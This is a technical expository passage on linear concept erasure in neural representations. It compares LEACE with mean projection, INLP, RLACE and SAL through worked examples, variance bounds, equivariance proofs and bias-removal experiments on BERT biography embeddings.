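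The edit removes as many dimensions as C has independent columns. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) used 32 continuous features from a sparse autoencoder as concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks representations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The fitted LEACE edits removed 32 dimensions in all six settings.

In the extreme case, C has d linearly independent columns, and PC = 0 forces P to be zero. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026), which uses a whole second embedding as the concept, gives an example. LEACE deletes everything in this example, even though some of the covariances are small, because PC = 0 requires removing every nonzero covariance regardless of its size.

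Fitting LEACE requires only μ, Σ and C, which a program can compute as running averages without storing the representations. The method does not train a probe or solve a minimax game, and Belrose and colleagues found it about a hundred times faster than RLACE.

### What changes if the edit can see the label

LEACE uses the score s as a stand-in for a label that it does not have. Belrose and colleagues also derive an edit for cases where the label z of each input is available, which they call Oracle LEACE. For one numerical concept it subtracts the regression of X on Z itself:

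x − c(z − E[Z])/Var(Z).

Both edits move points along c. The edit size is ‖c‖²/Var(Z) for the oracle and ‖c‖²/Var(s) for LEACE, so the oracle's edit is R² times the size of LEACE's, where R² is the share of the variance of Z that the best linear probe explains. If R² is 0.25, LEACE's edit is four times as large as the oracle's.

The oracle's edit shrinks as the concept gets weaker, but LEACE's need not. If c falls to a tenth of its length and Σ stays the same, the oracle's edit size falls by a factor of 100, while LEACE's does not change because its formula depends only on the direction of c. When s predicts Z poorly, LEACE moves many points by amounts that do not match their labels, and it has to move them further to cancel the same covariance. In the four-point dataset, the probe recovers Z exactly, so R² is 1 and the two edits are identical.

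### Direction of movement and readout

With the mean restored, and using cᵀΣ⁻¹c = wᵀc, the one-column edit is

x − c · wᵀ(x − μ)/(wᵀc).

In this formula, the vector c is the direction in which every point moves. The vector w is the readout, a set of weights that gives each point a score, and that score determines how far the point moves.

The least-squares probe outputs wᵀμ for every edited point, because the subtracted term cancels wᵀ(x − μ). The edited points therefore all lie on one hyperplane. One INLP round with the same probe moves points onto the same hyperplane, but it moves them along w, whereas LEACE moves them along c, as mean projection does.

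| Edit | Points move along | Readout | Guards Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| One INLP round with a least-squares probe | w | w | Only if w is parallel to c |
| Mean projection | c | c | Yes |
| LEACE | c | w | Yes |

Mean projection and LEACE differ only in their readout. Mean projection uses cᵀ(x − μ), which measures all variation along c, whether or not it is related to Z. In the four-point dataset, this readout is X₂ = X₁ + Z, so mean projection removes both X₁ and Z from the second coordinate. LEACE's readout is X₂ − X₁ = Z, so it removes only Z.

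The same separation matters when an edit is meant to reverse a concept, as in some kinds of steering. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that the smallest affine edit that flips the sign of the covariance with Z moves each point in the same direction as LEACE, but twice as far. On the four points, this edit gives (X₁, X₁ − Z), which swaps the two values of Z and leaves X₁ alone. Doubling mean projection gives (X₁, −X₁ − Z), which also flips the covariance with Z but reverses the contribution of X₁ to the second coordinate.

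LEACE can move points in a very different direction from the one that best predicts the concept. For example, suppose Z is the coordinate dᵀX along some chosen vector d. The cross-covariance of X with Z is c = Σd, so the least-squares probe is w = Σ⁻¹Σd = d, but LEACE moves points along Σd. Removing d by orthogonal projection would make dᵀX constant, but other coordinates that were correlated with it could still predict its original value.

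*When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* applies this to several directions at once. If the directions are the rows of a matrix D, LEACE should move points within the column span of ΣDᵀ. The paper computed this subspace from the training covariance and compared it with the subspace in which its fitted LEACE edits moved points. The largest angle between the two was below a thousandth of a degree in every fit.

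### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists distinguished w from c before LEACE existed. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) warns against reading a classifier's weights as a map of where in the brain a signal is. It calls the weights that extract a signal from the measurement channels a filter. The corresponding pattern lists how strongly the signal appears in each channel.

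For a filter w that extracts one signal, the pattern is proportional to Σw. Least squares gives w = Σ⁻¹c, so Σw = c. The probe's weights are therefore the filter, and c is the pattern. LEACE measures the concept with the filter and subtracts it along the pattern.

The first example from Haufe and colleagues has the same structure as the four-point dataset, with the coordinates swapped. One channel records the signal plus a distractor such as the heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. The best filter is (1, −1), which gives the two channels weights of equal size, while the pattern is (1, 0). The second channel contains none of the signal, so a surgeon who used the filter weights to locate the signal would look in a place where it is absent.

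In a second example, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel's mean differs between the classes. The noise in the two channels is correlated, and the best classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2). The second channel has no class information on its own, but it gets twice the weight of the first because it helps cancel the noise. Using both channels raises the correlation with the label from 0.83, for the first channel alone, to 0.92.

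An INLP round with these weights would only shrink the distance between the class means from 3 to 2.68, and part of the remaining difference would lie in the second channel, where there was none before. LEACE uses the same weights to set how far each point moves, but it moves the points horizontally, which makes the class means equal.

Recordings of real brain activity also support reading the pattern as the location of the signal. Haufe and colleagues extracted five components of the alpha rhythm, a strong oscillation in the resting brain, from scalp recordings. For each component, a single electrical source in the brain reproduced the pattern with a correlation of 0.96 to 0.98, while the best single source for the filter reached only 0.27 to 0.56.

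### Whitening makes the two directions agree

Filters differ from patterns because the features have unequal variances or are correlated. Whitening removes both causes by multiplying the centred data by a matrix W that makes the features uncorrelated, each with variance 1. The standard choice is W = Σ^(−1/2), a symmetric matrix that satisfies WΣW = I.

In whitened coordinates, the covariance between the representation and the concept is Wc. The least-squares weights are the inverse of the representation's covariance matrix times Wc. Whitening makes that matrix I, so the weights are also Wc. The edit therefore moves representations along the same direction that the probe reads. As a result, INLP with a least-squares probe, mean projection and LEACE all make the same edit, and INLP finishes in one round.

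A common steering method suppresses a behaviour in a language model by applying mean projection to its representations. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that this is exactly LEACE if the representations have mean zero and identity covariance.

LEACE can therefore reach its solution on ordinary data in three steps:

1. Whiten the data by computing W(x − μ).
2. Project orthogonally, removing the component along Wc.
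3. Undo the whitening by multiplying by W⁻¹, and add μ back.

Multiplying the three matrices together gives

W⁻¹ (I − WccᵀW/(cᵀW²c)) W = I − ccᵀW²/(cᵀW²c).

Since W² = Σ⁻¹, this is the formula from the coordinate-by-coordinate derivation. The projection in step 2 is orthogonal, but whitening stretches some directions more than others, so undoing the stretch makes the overall projection oblique.

For the four points, W is 1/√5 times the matrix with rows (3, −1) and (−1, 2). The vector Wc is (−0.45, 0.89), so step 2 projects onto the line through (0.89, 0.45).

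| Z | Original | Whitened | Projected | Unwhitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (0.45, 1.34) | (0.89, 0.45) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1.34, −0.45) | (0.89, 0.45) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1.34, 0.45) | (−0.89, −0.45) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−0.45, −1.34) | (−0.89, −0.45) | (−1, −1) |

The original points are the corners of a parallelogram, which whitening turns into a square. Two opposite sides of the square each join two points that differ only in Z. These sides are parallel to Wc, so the projection collapses each one to a single point. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* whitens with a triangular matrix instead of the symmetric one. In this example, the triangular matrix would turn (X₁, X₂) into (X₁, Z), and the final edit would be the same.

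Step 2 minimises distance in the whitened coordinates, while the original problem is to minimise distance in the original coordinates. Both problems have the same solution by the coordinate-by-coordinate derivation, because each whitened coordinate is a linear combination of the original ones, and the residual of a linear combination is the same combination of the residuals.

*Measurement-Gated Provenance Attenuation for Frozen EEG Representations* (2026) gives a direct argument for the projection in step 2. For two classes, v is the difference between their whitened means, and F is the edit's matrix. The edit size in whitened coordinates is the sum of the squared entries of F − I, plus a term that is the same for every F with Fv = 0. The smallest edit therefore uses the matrix closest to I that sends v to zero, which is I − vvᵀ/‖v‖².

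That paper whitens with the within-class covariance, while LEACE uses the covariance of all the data. For a yes-or-no concept, both give the same projection. The overall covariance is the average within-class covariance plus p(1 − p)δδᵀ, where δ is the difference between the class means and p is the share of members. The extra term changes the length of Σ⁻¹δ but not its direction, so the readout in LEACE has the same direction as the weights of linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that uses the within-class covariance. Haufe and colleagues use this kind of classifier in their second example.

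With several concept columns, step 2 removes the whole column space of WC. Belrose and colleagues write the result with pseudoinverses so that it also covers data in which some directions have zero variance, as always happens when there are fewer examples than dimensions. A direction with zero variance in the fitting data has zero covariance with everything in that data, so it contains nothing to erase, and LEACE leaves it unchanged.

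### A right angle in the Mahalanobis inner product

Whether the LEACE projection is oblique depends on the inner product used to measure angles. The Mahalanobis inner product of vectors x and y is xᵀΣ⁻¹y, which equals the ordinary dot product of Wx and Wy. Under this inner product, a step of a given Euclidean length is longer in directions where the data vary less.

The kernel of LEACE is the line along c. Its range is the set of vectors y with wᵀy = 0. Since w = Σ⁻¹c, these vectors satisfy cᵀΣ⁻¹y = 0, which means they are perpendicular to c under the Mahalanobis inner product. LEACE is therefore an orthogonal projection under that inner product, as mean projection is under the ordinary one.

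In two dimensions, the points at a fixed Mahalanobis distance from the mean form an ellipse, longest in the direction where the data are most spread out. A line from the centre in the direction c meets the ellipse at a point, and the range of LEACE is parallel to the tangent at that point. Whitening turns the ellipse into a circle, where the tangent is perpendicular to the radius.

All four points of the example lie on the ellipse 2x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + x₂² = 2. The direction c is vertical, and the line through the origin along c meets the ellipse at (0, √2), where the tangent has slope 1. The range of LEACE is the line through the origin parallel to this tangent, x₁ = x₂.

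The choice of inner product also determines which other information the edit preserves. Let c_Y be the covariance of X with Y, a label for some other task. The edit changes this covariance to Pc_Y. Mean projection leaves c_Y unchanged if c_Y is perpendicular to c in the ordinary sense, while LEACE leaves it unchanged if the two are perpendicular in the Mahalanobis sense.

The method of Holstege and colleagues also requires c_Y, the covariance with the task, to stay the same. They point out that it agrees with LEACE only if c and c_Y are perpendicular after whitening, which can be counterintuitive because being perpendicular in the original space is not enough. The condition is that cᵀΣ⁻¹c_Y, the covariance between the least-squares predictions of Z and of Y, is zero. LEACE therefore preserves c_Y exactly when those two predictions are uncorrelated.

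If the task label in the four-point dataset is X₁, its covariance with X is c_Y = (1, 1), which is at a Euclidean angle of 45 degrees to c = (0, 1). The least-squares predictions of the task label and the concept from X are X₁ and Z, which are independent, so c_Y and c are perpendicular in the Mahalanobis sense. LEACE keeps c_Y at (1, 1), while mean projection changes it to (1, 0).

### When the two projections coincide

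LEACE is an orthogonal projection in the ordinary sense when its readout is parallel to its direction of movement. When Z has one column, this requires c to be an eigenvector of Σ, which means the difference between the class means must lie along a principal axis of the data. A single INLP round with a least-squares probe guards Z under the same condition.

When C has several columns, the projection is orthogonal only if the column space of C is invariant under Σ, meaning that Σ maps every vector in that space to a vector in the same space. The individual columns need not be eigenvectors of Σ. Belrose and colleagues state an equivalent condition, that the whitening matrix W commutes with the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WC.

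Statisticians found the same condition in the 1960s while studying regression. Ordinary least squares fits a vector of observations with a combination of explanatory variables and gives every squared error equal weight. Generalized least squares adjusts for errors that have unequal variances or are correlated. If x − μ plays the part of the observations, the columns of C are the explanatory variables and Σ is the covariance of the errors, then the generalized fit is

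C(CᵀΣ⁻¹C)⁺CᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ).

LEACE subtracts this fit from x. If the data are centred and SAL removes the whole column space of C, SAL subtracts the ordinary least-squares fit. The two erasure methods therefore agree exactly when the two regressions agree, and the conditions for that are an old question.

*Parameter-free conditions for equality of general ridge estimators under spatial error models* (Mukasa, 2026) reviews and extends the classical conditions under which the regressions agree. Zyskind showed in 1967 that they agree if the error covariance commutes with the orthogonal projection onto the explanatory variables' column space. Kruskal showed in 1968 that this column space must be invariant under the covariance for them to agree. Mukasa studies such conditions because a statistician who knows they hold does not need to estimate the error correlations. Similarly, someone who knew that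 c was an eigenvector of Σ could get the LEACE edit by mean projection, without estimating Σ.

This happens, for example, when the two classes form round clouds of equal spread. The covariance within each class is then σ²I, and the overall covariance is σ²I + p(1 − p)δδᵀ. The data are not white, because the gap between the classes stretches them along δ. But δ is an eigenvector of the overall covariance, so mean projection is the smallest edit that guards the concept.

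A single filter w is proportional to its pattern exactly when w is an eigenvector of Σ. Haufe and colleagues write that the channels must be uncorrelated, but two correlated channels with equal variances also meet the condition when w = (1, 1). Uncorrelated features with unequal variances can fail it, as in the earlier example, where the variances were 1 and 100 and c and w were 79 degrees apart.

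How far apart c and w can be depends on how unequal the variances are. Let κ be the largest variance in any direction divided by the smallest. By a standard inequality, the angle θ between c and Σ⁻¹c satisfies

cos θ ≥ 2√κ/(1 + κ).

When κ is 1, the angle must be zero. When κ is 100, it can be as large as 79 degrees, so the earlier example is the worst case for its variances. In the four-point dataset, κ is about 6.9, which allows at most 48 degrees, and the actual angle is 45. When κ is 10,000, the limit is about 89 degrees. The angle can be small at any κ, because w and c may be almost parallel when the concept lies close to a principal axis.

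## How much unrelated variance each projection removes

Mean projection and LEACE both move points along c and differ only in how far. Mean projection usually moves points further than guardedness requires, because its readout mixes in variation unrelated to Z. The excess can be very large when the data vary much more in some directions than in others. LEACE makes the smallest affine edit that achieves guardedness, but even that edit can remove much variation that Z does not account for.

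### The necessary part and the excess

Take centred data and a concept with one column c. Every guarding projection whose kernel is the line along c has the form

x − c(aᵀx), where aᵀc = 1.

This is the earlier formula with a = v/(vᵀc). The projection moves each point by aᵀx times c, so its edit size is

‖c‖² Var(aᵀX).

The factor ‖c‖² is the same for every such projection. The comparison therefore comes down to the variance of the readout aᵀX.

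The least-squares weights w = Σ⁻¹c satisfy the condition aᵀc = 1 once they are divided by cᵀΣ⁻¹c. Any other permitted a is this vector plus some remainder n:

a = Σ⁻¹c/(cᵀΣ⁻¹c) + n.

Both a and the scaled weights have a dot product of 1 with c, so nᵀc = 0. The combination nᵀX therefore has zero covariance with Z, which makes it unrelated variance. It also has zero covariance with the probe's score, since nᵀΣ(Σ⁻¹c) = nᵀc = 0. The two variances therefore add:

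Var(aᵀX) = 1/(cᵀΣ⁻¹c) + Var(nᵀX).

The first term is unavoidable for any projection with this kernel. The second is the excess, which LEACE sets to zero by choosing n = 0. This result follows from the definition of edit size and is not a published theorem.

In the four-point dataset, the projection onto the line of slope q has the readout X₂ − qX₁, which equals Z + (1 − q)X₁. Its variance is 1 + (1 − q)², where the 1 comes from Z and (1 − q)² is the excess. The excess is 1 for mean projection (q = 0) and 0 for LEACE (q = 1).

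For both of these methods, the total variance falls by the edit size. This is not true of other oblique projections. The four points start with a total variance of 3, and projecting onto a line of slope q leaves 1 + q². Projecting onto a line of slope 2 guards Z with an edit size of 2, the same as mean projection, but raises the total variance to 5.

### An arithmetic and a harmonic mean

Putting each method's readout into the formula gives

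- ‖c‖²/(cᵀΣ⁻¹c) for LEACE
- cᵀΣc/‖c‖² for mean projection.

These expressions are easier to compare along the principal axes of the data. Let λᵢ be the variance along axis i, and let pᵢ be the share of ‖c‖² along that axis. The edit size of mean projection is the weighted arithmetic mean of the variances, Σᵢ pᵢλᵢ, where Σᵢ denotes a sum over the axes. For LEACE, it is the weighted harmonic mean, 1/Σᵢ(pᵢ/λᵢ).

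Small values pull a harmonic mean down sharply. If c has even a modest component along an axis where the data vary little, LEACE can measure the concept there with little interference from anything else. Mean projection weights each axis by its share of ‖c‖², regardless of the variance along it. For the four points, the principal variances are 2.62 and 0.38, with 72% of ‖c‖² along the first axis and 28% along the second. Weighted by these shares, the arithmetic mean of the variances is 2 and the harmonic mean is 1.

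The Kantorovich inequality limits how far apart the two means can be. With κ as the condition number of Σ, its largest variance divided by its smallest,

(edit size of mean projection)/(edit size of LEACE) ≤ (κ + 1)²/(4κ).

| Condition number κ | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|
| 6.85 (the four points) | 2.25 |
| 10 | 3.03 |
| 100 | 25.5 |
| 1,000 | 250.5 |

The actual ratio for the four points is 2, close to the limit of 2.25. For large κ, the limit is roughly κ/4.

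This bound on erasure is another short derivation, but Diskin and Wiesel (2024) proved the same inequality for signal detection in *On the normalized signal to noise ratio in covariance estimation*. A detector looks for a known signal vector s in noise with covariance matrix N, using a weighted sum vᵀx. Its signal-to-noise ratio is (vᵀs)²/(vᵀNv). With c in place of s and Σ in place of N, the edit size of a projection with readout v is ‖c‖² divided by this ratio. The readout that gives the smallest edit therefore also gives the detector with the highest signal-to-noise ratio.

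The best detector uses the weights N⁻¹s, which correspond to LEACE. A detector built on the false assumption that the noise is white uses s itself, which corresponds to mean projection. Diskin and Wiesel show that, for the worst signal, using a false covariance reduces the signal-to-noise ratio to 4κ/(κ + 1)² of its best value. When the false covariance is the identity, κ is the condition number of the true one. The worst signal lies halfway between the axes of largest and smallest variance.

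This worst case occurs, for example, when two uncorrelated features have variances 1 and 100 and each has covariance 0.5 with the concept. Then c = (0.5, 0.5), and the edit size is 50.5 for mean projection and 1.98 for LEACE. Mean projection deletes half of the total variance of 101. Nearly all of what it deletes comes from the second feature, whose correlation with the concept is only 0.05 if the concept has variance 1.

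In the earlier example with the same two variances, c = (0.5, 5) and the angle between c and w is the widest that κ = 100 allows. The edit sizes are 99.0 for mean projection and 50.5 for LEACE, a ratio of only about 2. A wide angle between c and w is therefore a poor predictor of how much unnecessary change mean projection makes.

That angle does determine how LEACE compares with one round of INLP using a least-squares probe. Both edits move points onto the same hyperplane, but INLP moves them perpendicular to it, while LEACE moves them at an angle θ to that perpendicular. INLP's edit size is therefore cos²θ times LEACE's, and equals 1.98 in this example. Although INLP's edit is smaller, it does not guard Z.

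Mean projection and LEACE coincide when c lies along a principal axis, but their edits can differ greatly in size even when c is close to one. Suppose κ is 1,000, with 99% of ‖c‖² along the axis of largest variance and 1% along the axis of smallest variance. Then c is less than 6 degrees from the axis of largest variance, but mean projection's edit is 10.9 times as large as LEACE's.

This matters for concepts that dominate a representation. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used LEACE to remove the source or language of documents from their embeddings, so that searches would match documents by content. Search results improved more where the first principal component explained more of the variance, with a correlation of 0.79. The paper attributes this to the concept tending to lie along this dominant direction. Even so, if the concept also has a small component in a low-variance direction,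 mean projection's edit could be much larger than LEACE's.

When a concept has several columns and SAL removes the entire column space of C, SAL's edit size is the variance of the data within that space. LEACE's edit is again the smallest possible, and a matrix version of the Kantorovich inequality gives the same limit on the ratio of the two edit sizes.

### What LEACE removes besides the concept

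The unavoidable term 1/(cᵀΣ⁻¹c) equals 1/Var(s), where s is the least-squares prediction of the centred concept. Usually s does not match Z perfectly. Regressing s on Z gives a slope equal to the probe's R², so

s = R²(Z − E[Z]) + e,

where e has zero covariance with Z. The part of s that follows Z accounts for a share R² of its variance, and e accounts for the remaining 1 − R².

LEACE removes all of s, so only a fraction R² of its edit size is due to Z. The edit size of oracle LEACE, which uses the labels, is exactly R² times that of LEACE.

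This matters more when a probe detects the concept less accurately. As a rough guide, suppose two equally common classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. If the best linear probe is 99.3% accurate, about the accuracy for gender in BERT's representations, R² is about 0.86 and LEACE's edit is 16% larger than the oracle's. If the probe is only 60% accurate, R² is about 0.06 and LEACE's edit is about 17 times as large as the oracle's.

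The four-point dataset has R² = 1, so we have to change it to show the effect. Suppose the concept to erase is Z′, a noisy copy of Z that agrees with it three times out of four. The covariance column shrinks from (0, 1) to (0, 0.5), and R² falls to 0.25. LEACE depends only on the direction of c, so it still maps every point to (X₁, X₁) and has an edit size of 1. It deletes all of Z, although Z′ explains only a quarter of Z's variance. Oracle LEACE subtracts Z′/2 from the second coordinate, which moves every point by half a unit and gives an edit size of 0.25.

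The smaller edit guards Z′ against linear probes but can make it easier for a nonlinear classifier to recover. After the oracle edit, the second coordinate minus the first equals Z − Z′/2, which is 0.5 or −1.5 when Z′ = 1, and −0.5 or 1.5 when Z′ = −1. A nonlinear classifier can therefore recover Z′ perfectly, whereas no classifier could do better than 75% on the original data.

In a blog post on the oracle method, EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, warns that in preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on the edited data often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI therefore suggests using the oracle edit mainly on the activations of a frozen model, which cannot adapt to the traces the edit leaves. Ordinary LEACE computes its output from x alone, so it cannot add information about Z.

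### The cheapest edit of each kind

A second post by EleutherAI fills the gap between the oracle and LEACE. It derives the smallest guarding edit when the output can be any function of x, linear or not, and calls it free-form LEACE. Instead of the linear prediction s, this method uses f(x) = E[Z | X = x], the average value of the concept among inputs with representation x. For one numerical concept, the edit is

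x − c(f(x) − E[Z])/Var(f(X)).

Its edit size is ‖c‖²/Var(f(X)). The variance of f(X) cannot exceed that of Z, and it is at least the variance of s, because f(X) is the best prediction of any kind and s is only the best linear one. This puts the four minimum edit sizes in order:

oracle ≤ free-form ≤ affine ≤ orthogonal.

The last step compares the best affine edit with the best orthogonal projection that removes a single direction. An orthogonal projection that removes more directions and still guards Z removes at least as much variance, because its kernel must contain c and the variance along each extra direction adds to the total removed.

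A variation on the four points distinguishes all four kinds. Let X₁ be +1 or −1 as before, and let X₂ = X₁ + T, where T is independent of X₁ and takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 equally often. The concept Z is again +1 or −1 and matches the sign of T three times out of four. Here c is still (0, 1).

| Smallest edit | What it may use | General edit size | New second coordinate | Edit size here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
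| Oracle | x and the label | ‖c‖²/Var(Z) | X₂ − Z | 1 |
| Free-form | any function of x | ‖c‖²/Var(f(X)) | X₂ − 2 × (sign of T) | 4 |
| Affine (LEACE) | an affine function of x | ‖c‖²/Var(s) | X₁ | 5 |
| Orthogonal (mean projection) | an orthogonal projection | cᵀΣc/‖c‖² | 0 | 6 |

The free-form edit can compute T from X₂ − X₁ and correct only for its sign, since its magnitude gives no further information about Z. LEACE has to subtract a multiple of T itself. Mean projection also removes X₁ from the second coordinate. The largest increase, from 1 to 4, comes from not having the label.

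Free-form LEACE avoids the oracle's leak because its output is a function of x, but f is hard to estimate in high dimensions. EleutherAI suggests that a neural network might learn f from a large dataset, but demonstrates the method only on a toy problem where f has an exact formula. LEACE does not need f, so it is the practical choice in most cases.

### Variance lost and information lost

Edit size measures how far the vectors move, not how much linear information they lose. On the original four points, mean projection outputs (X₁, 0) and LEACE outputs (X₁, X₁). These contain the same information, even though the first has a total variance of 1 and the second has a total variance of 2.

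The same is true in general. Let P and Q be two projections with the same kernel. The difference between x and Px lies in that kernel, so Q sends it to zero, and Q(Px) = Qx. Applying LEACE's matrix to centred data after mean projection therefore gives the same output as LEACE alone, and applying mean projection after LEACE gives the same output as mean projection alone. Holstege and colleagues use this fact to prove that the choice of range does not affect how much linear information about another variable is lost, and hence that an unregularised linear classifier retrained after the edit makes the same predictions whichever range is used.

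The excess nᵀX is still present after mean projection because nᵀc = 0, so moving points along c does not change it. Mean projection subtracts a multiple of nᵀX from every coordinate where c is not zero, but a linear readout with weights n still recovers nᵀX in full. The only combination that both methods destroy is s. Everything that remains is uncorrelated with s, so no linear readout can predict s.

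INLP is different because each further round destroys another linear combination. After INLP removes 100 directions, no choice of range could recover the 99 combinations destroyed after the first round.

*Hidden not Deleted* cautions that how much an edit shortens a direction does not determine how much the error of a later prediction grows, and that LEACE's guarantee of least distortion does not ensure that any particular task is preserved.

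### Erasing gender from BERT's biographies

Belrose and colleagues tested the effects of these differences in a real model, using the same short biographies as the RLACE experiments, which cover 28 professions. According to *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), 30% of the biographies are of professors, so always guessing that profession, the most common one, should be 30% accurate.

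Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's last-layer representation of each biography, trained a new logistic regression to recover it, and plotted the classifier's accuracy against edit size. The plot shows INLP and RLACE with several different numbers of directions removed, while LEACE removes only one. Only LEACE reduced gender accuracy to chance with a small edit. RLACE came close, but INLP did not.

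According to the theory, RLACE does so well because it approximates mean projection when it has one direction to remove, so the extra variance it removes is close to the excess in a single readout. In a LessWrong comment, Ravfogel, first author on both the INLP and RLACE papers, similarly attributed RLACE's smaller effect on the representation to its removing only one direction.

INLP's edit gets larger with every direction it removes. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that once a representation is guarded, further INLP rounds can behave much like random projections. A random direction carries an average share of the total variance, so removing 100 random directions from a 300-dimensional representation would remove about a third of its variance.

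RLACE may also have benefited from preprocessing. Ravfogel and colleagues reduced the representations to 300 dimensions by keeping the principal components with the most variance. This discards the low-variance directions where LEACE has the greatest advantage over mean projection, and so lowers the maximum ratio between the two methods' edit sizes.

Belrose and colleagues also applied the original profession classifier to the edited representations, and its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. To measure bias, they calculated the difference between the shares of men and women in each profession whom the classifier identified correctly (the true-positive-rate gap), then took the root mean square over all professions. LEACE reduced this figure from 0.198 to 0.084.

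Refitting the classifier on the edited representations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap again, to 0.158. A new classifier can bring back much of the bias because guarding gender overall does not guard it within each profession.

Ravfogel and colleagues reported the same kind of gap for INLP and RLACE, using a refitted profession classifier on frozen BERT representations:

| Edit | Directions removed | True-positive-rate gap | Correlation of gap with share of women |
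|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.145 | 0.813 |
| INLP | 1 | 0.137 | 0.816 |
| INLP | 100 | 0.099 | 0.604 |
| RLACE | 1 | 0.109 | 0.680 |
| RLACE | 100 | 0.102 | 0.615 |

The last column shows how closely a profession's gap follows the share of women in it. INLP with 100 directions did slightly better than one-direction RLACE on both measures of bias, but the earlier results showed that it lowered profession accuracy far more. Because the classifier was new, this drop probably reflects lost linear information, not just moved features. The gaps here are not directly comparable with those in the LEACE experiment, where the unedited representations already had a gap of 0.198.

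Removing extra directions lowered accuracy much less when Ravfogel and colleagues first fine-tuned BERT to predict professions. Accuracy was 85.12% without an edit, 85.09% after RLACE removed one direction and 84.98% after INLP removed 100. Fine-tuning may have made the profession so prominent that losing 100 other directions hardly affected accuracy. The gap also changed less, from 0.123 to 0.117 with RLACE and 0.113 with INLP.

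Holstege and colleagues tested the readout more directly by comparing LEACE with SAL (here the same as mean projection) on all 28 professions. With the last layer unchanged, profession accuracy fell from 81.31% to 78.35% after SAL, but only to 81.07% after LEACE. LEACE also narrowed the true-positive-rate gap more, from 14.20 to 12.12 percentage points, compared with 13.26 for SAL.

With a retrained last layer, accuracy was 81.47% after SAL and 81.62% after LEACE, a difference well within the standard errors. Consistent with the theory, SAL's extra loss of accuracy with the old layer came from changing the coordinates that layer relied on, and a new layer could still use the information.

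A smaller edit helps much less when the task itself is closely related to the concept. In another experiment, Holstege and colleagues selected biographies so that the professor and male labels agreed 90% of the time. LEACE kept 7% of the covariance between the representation and the professor label, measured by squared length, and SAL kept 0.1%. Most of that covariance lay along c, which both methods must remove.

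## What happens when the representation's coordinates change

Doubling one feature of a representation, or adding one feature to another, doesn't change the information it contains, and a linear probe can compensate by adjusting its weights. LEACE gives the same result whether it runs before or after such a change. Mean projection, SAL, RLACE and INLP generally do not, because they rely on right angles, which the change may not preserve.

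### How Σ, c and w change

A linear reparameterization replaces each representation x by Ax, where A is an invertible d × d matrix. A matrix that multiplies X comes out of a covariance, so the quantities behind LEACE change as follows:

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance matrix of X | Σ | AΣAᵀ |
| Covariance of X with Z | c | Ac |
| Least-squares probe weights | w = Σ⁻¹c | (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹Ac = A⁻ᵀw |

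Here A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of Aᵀ. The new weights give every input the same score as before, since (A⁻ᵀw)ᵀAx = wᵀx.

The vectors c and w change in different ways. If A doubles the first coordinate of the data, the first entry of c also doubles, while the first entry of w halves to compensate. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) proves that in two or more dimensions, no nonzero rule can turn probe weights into movements consistently in all coordinate systems unless it uses something extra, such as an inner product.

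INLP uses w directly as a direction of movement, which amounts to choosing the Euclidean inner product. Steering does the same when it adds a probe's weights to a representation, and Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) call this a type mismatch in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. LEACE gets its direction of movement from c = Σw. This relation holds in any coordinates, because (AΣAᵀ)(A⁻ᵀw) = AΣw = Ac.

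### The proof for LEACE

For one concept column, the LEACE matrix is P = I − cwᵀ/(wᵀc). Putting in the new c and w gives

I − Ac wᵀA⁻¹/(wᵀA⁻¹Ac) = A(I − cwᵀ/(wᵀc))A⁻¹ = APA⁻¹.

Applying APA⁻¹ to Ax gives APx, which is the old edited vector in the new coordinates. The mean changes from μ to Aμ, so the same holds when the data are not centred. With several concept columns, C becomes AC, and CᵀΣ⁻¹C in the LEACE formula stays the same because the factors of A cancel. The new projection matrix is again APA⁻¹.

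This property is called equivariance. A procedure is equivariant if changing its input and then running it gives the same result as running it and then making the matching change to its output. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) defines invariance as the special case in which the output does not change.

LEACE is equivariant but not invariant, since the entries of APA⁻¹ usually differ from those of P. Some facts about the edit are invariant, including the probe's R², the number of dimensions removed and whether the edited data guard Z. Yao and colleagues recommend requiring a procedure to be equivariant and the conclusion drawn from it to be invariant.

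### One edit for every inner product

A symmetric matrix M with only positive eigenvalues defines an inner product xᵀMy, under which a vector x has squared length xᵀMx. Setting M = I gives the Euclidean inner product, and M = Σ⁻¹ gives the Mahalanobis one. Belrose and colleagues prove that LEACE minimises the mean squared change under every such M at once.

Equivariance gives a short proof of this theorem. Take centred data and run LEACE on AX. Among the edits that guard Z, it finds the one with the smallest Euclidean size in the new coordinates. Written in terms of the original coordinates, that size is

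E‖A(PX − X)‖² = E[(PX − X)ᵀAᵀA(PX − X)],

which is the edit size under M = AᵀA. By equivariance, the edit that minimises it is the ordinary LEACE edit. Every permitted M equals AᵀA for some invertible A, so the argument covers them all.

It may seem odd that the norm drops out of the answer while the data covariance stays in. The two play different parts. A projection that removes only c moves each centred point by aᵀx times c, so its edit size under M is

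(cᵀMc) Var(aᵀX).

Every permitted projection moves points along c, so the norm scales the size of that movement by the same factor for all of them. We choose the readout aᵀX, and the covariance determines its variance.

The proof by Belrose and colleagues covers all matrices with PC = 0. They pick perpendicular axes in which M is diagonal, with entries m₁, …, m_d. The edit size is then a weighted sum of the separate least-squares problems for each coordinate:

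m₁E(p₁ᵀX − X₁)² + … + m_dE(p_dᵀX − X_d)².

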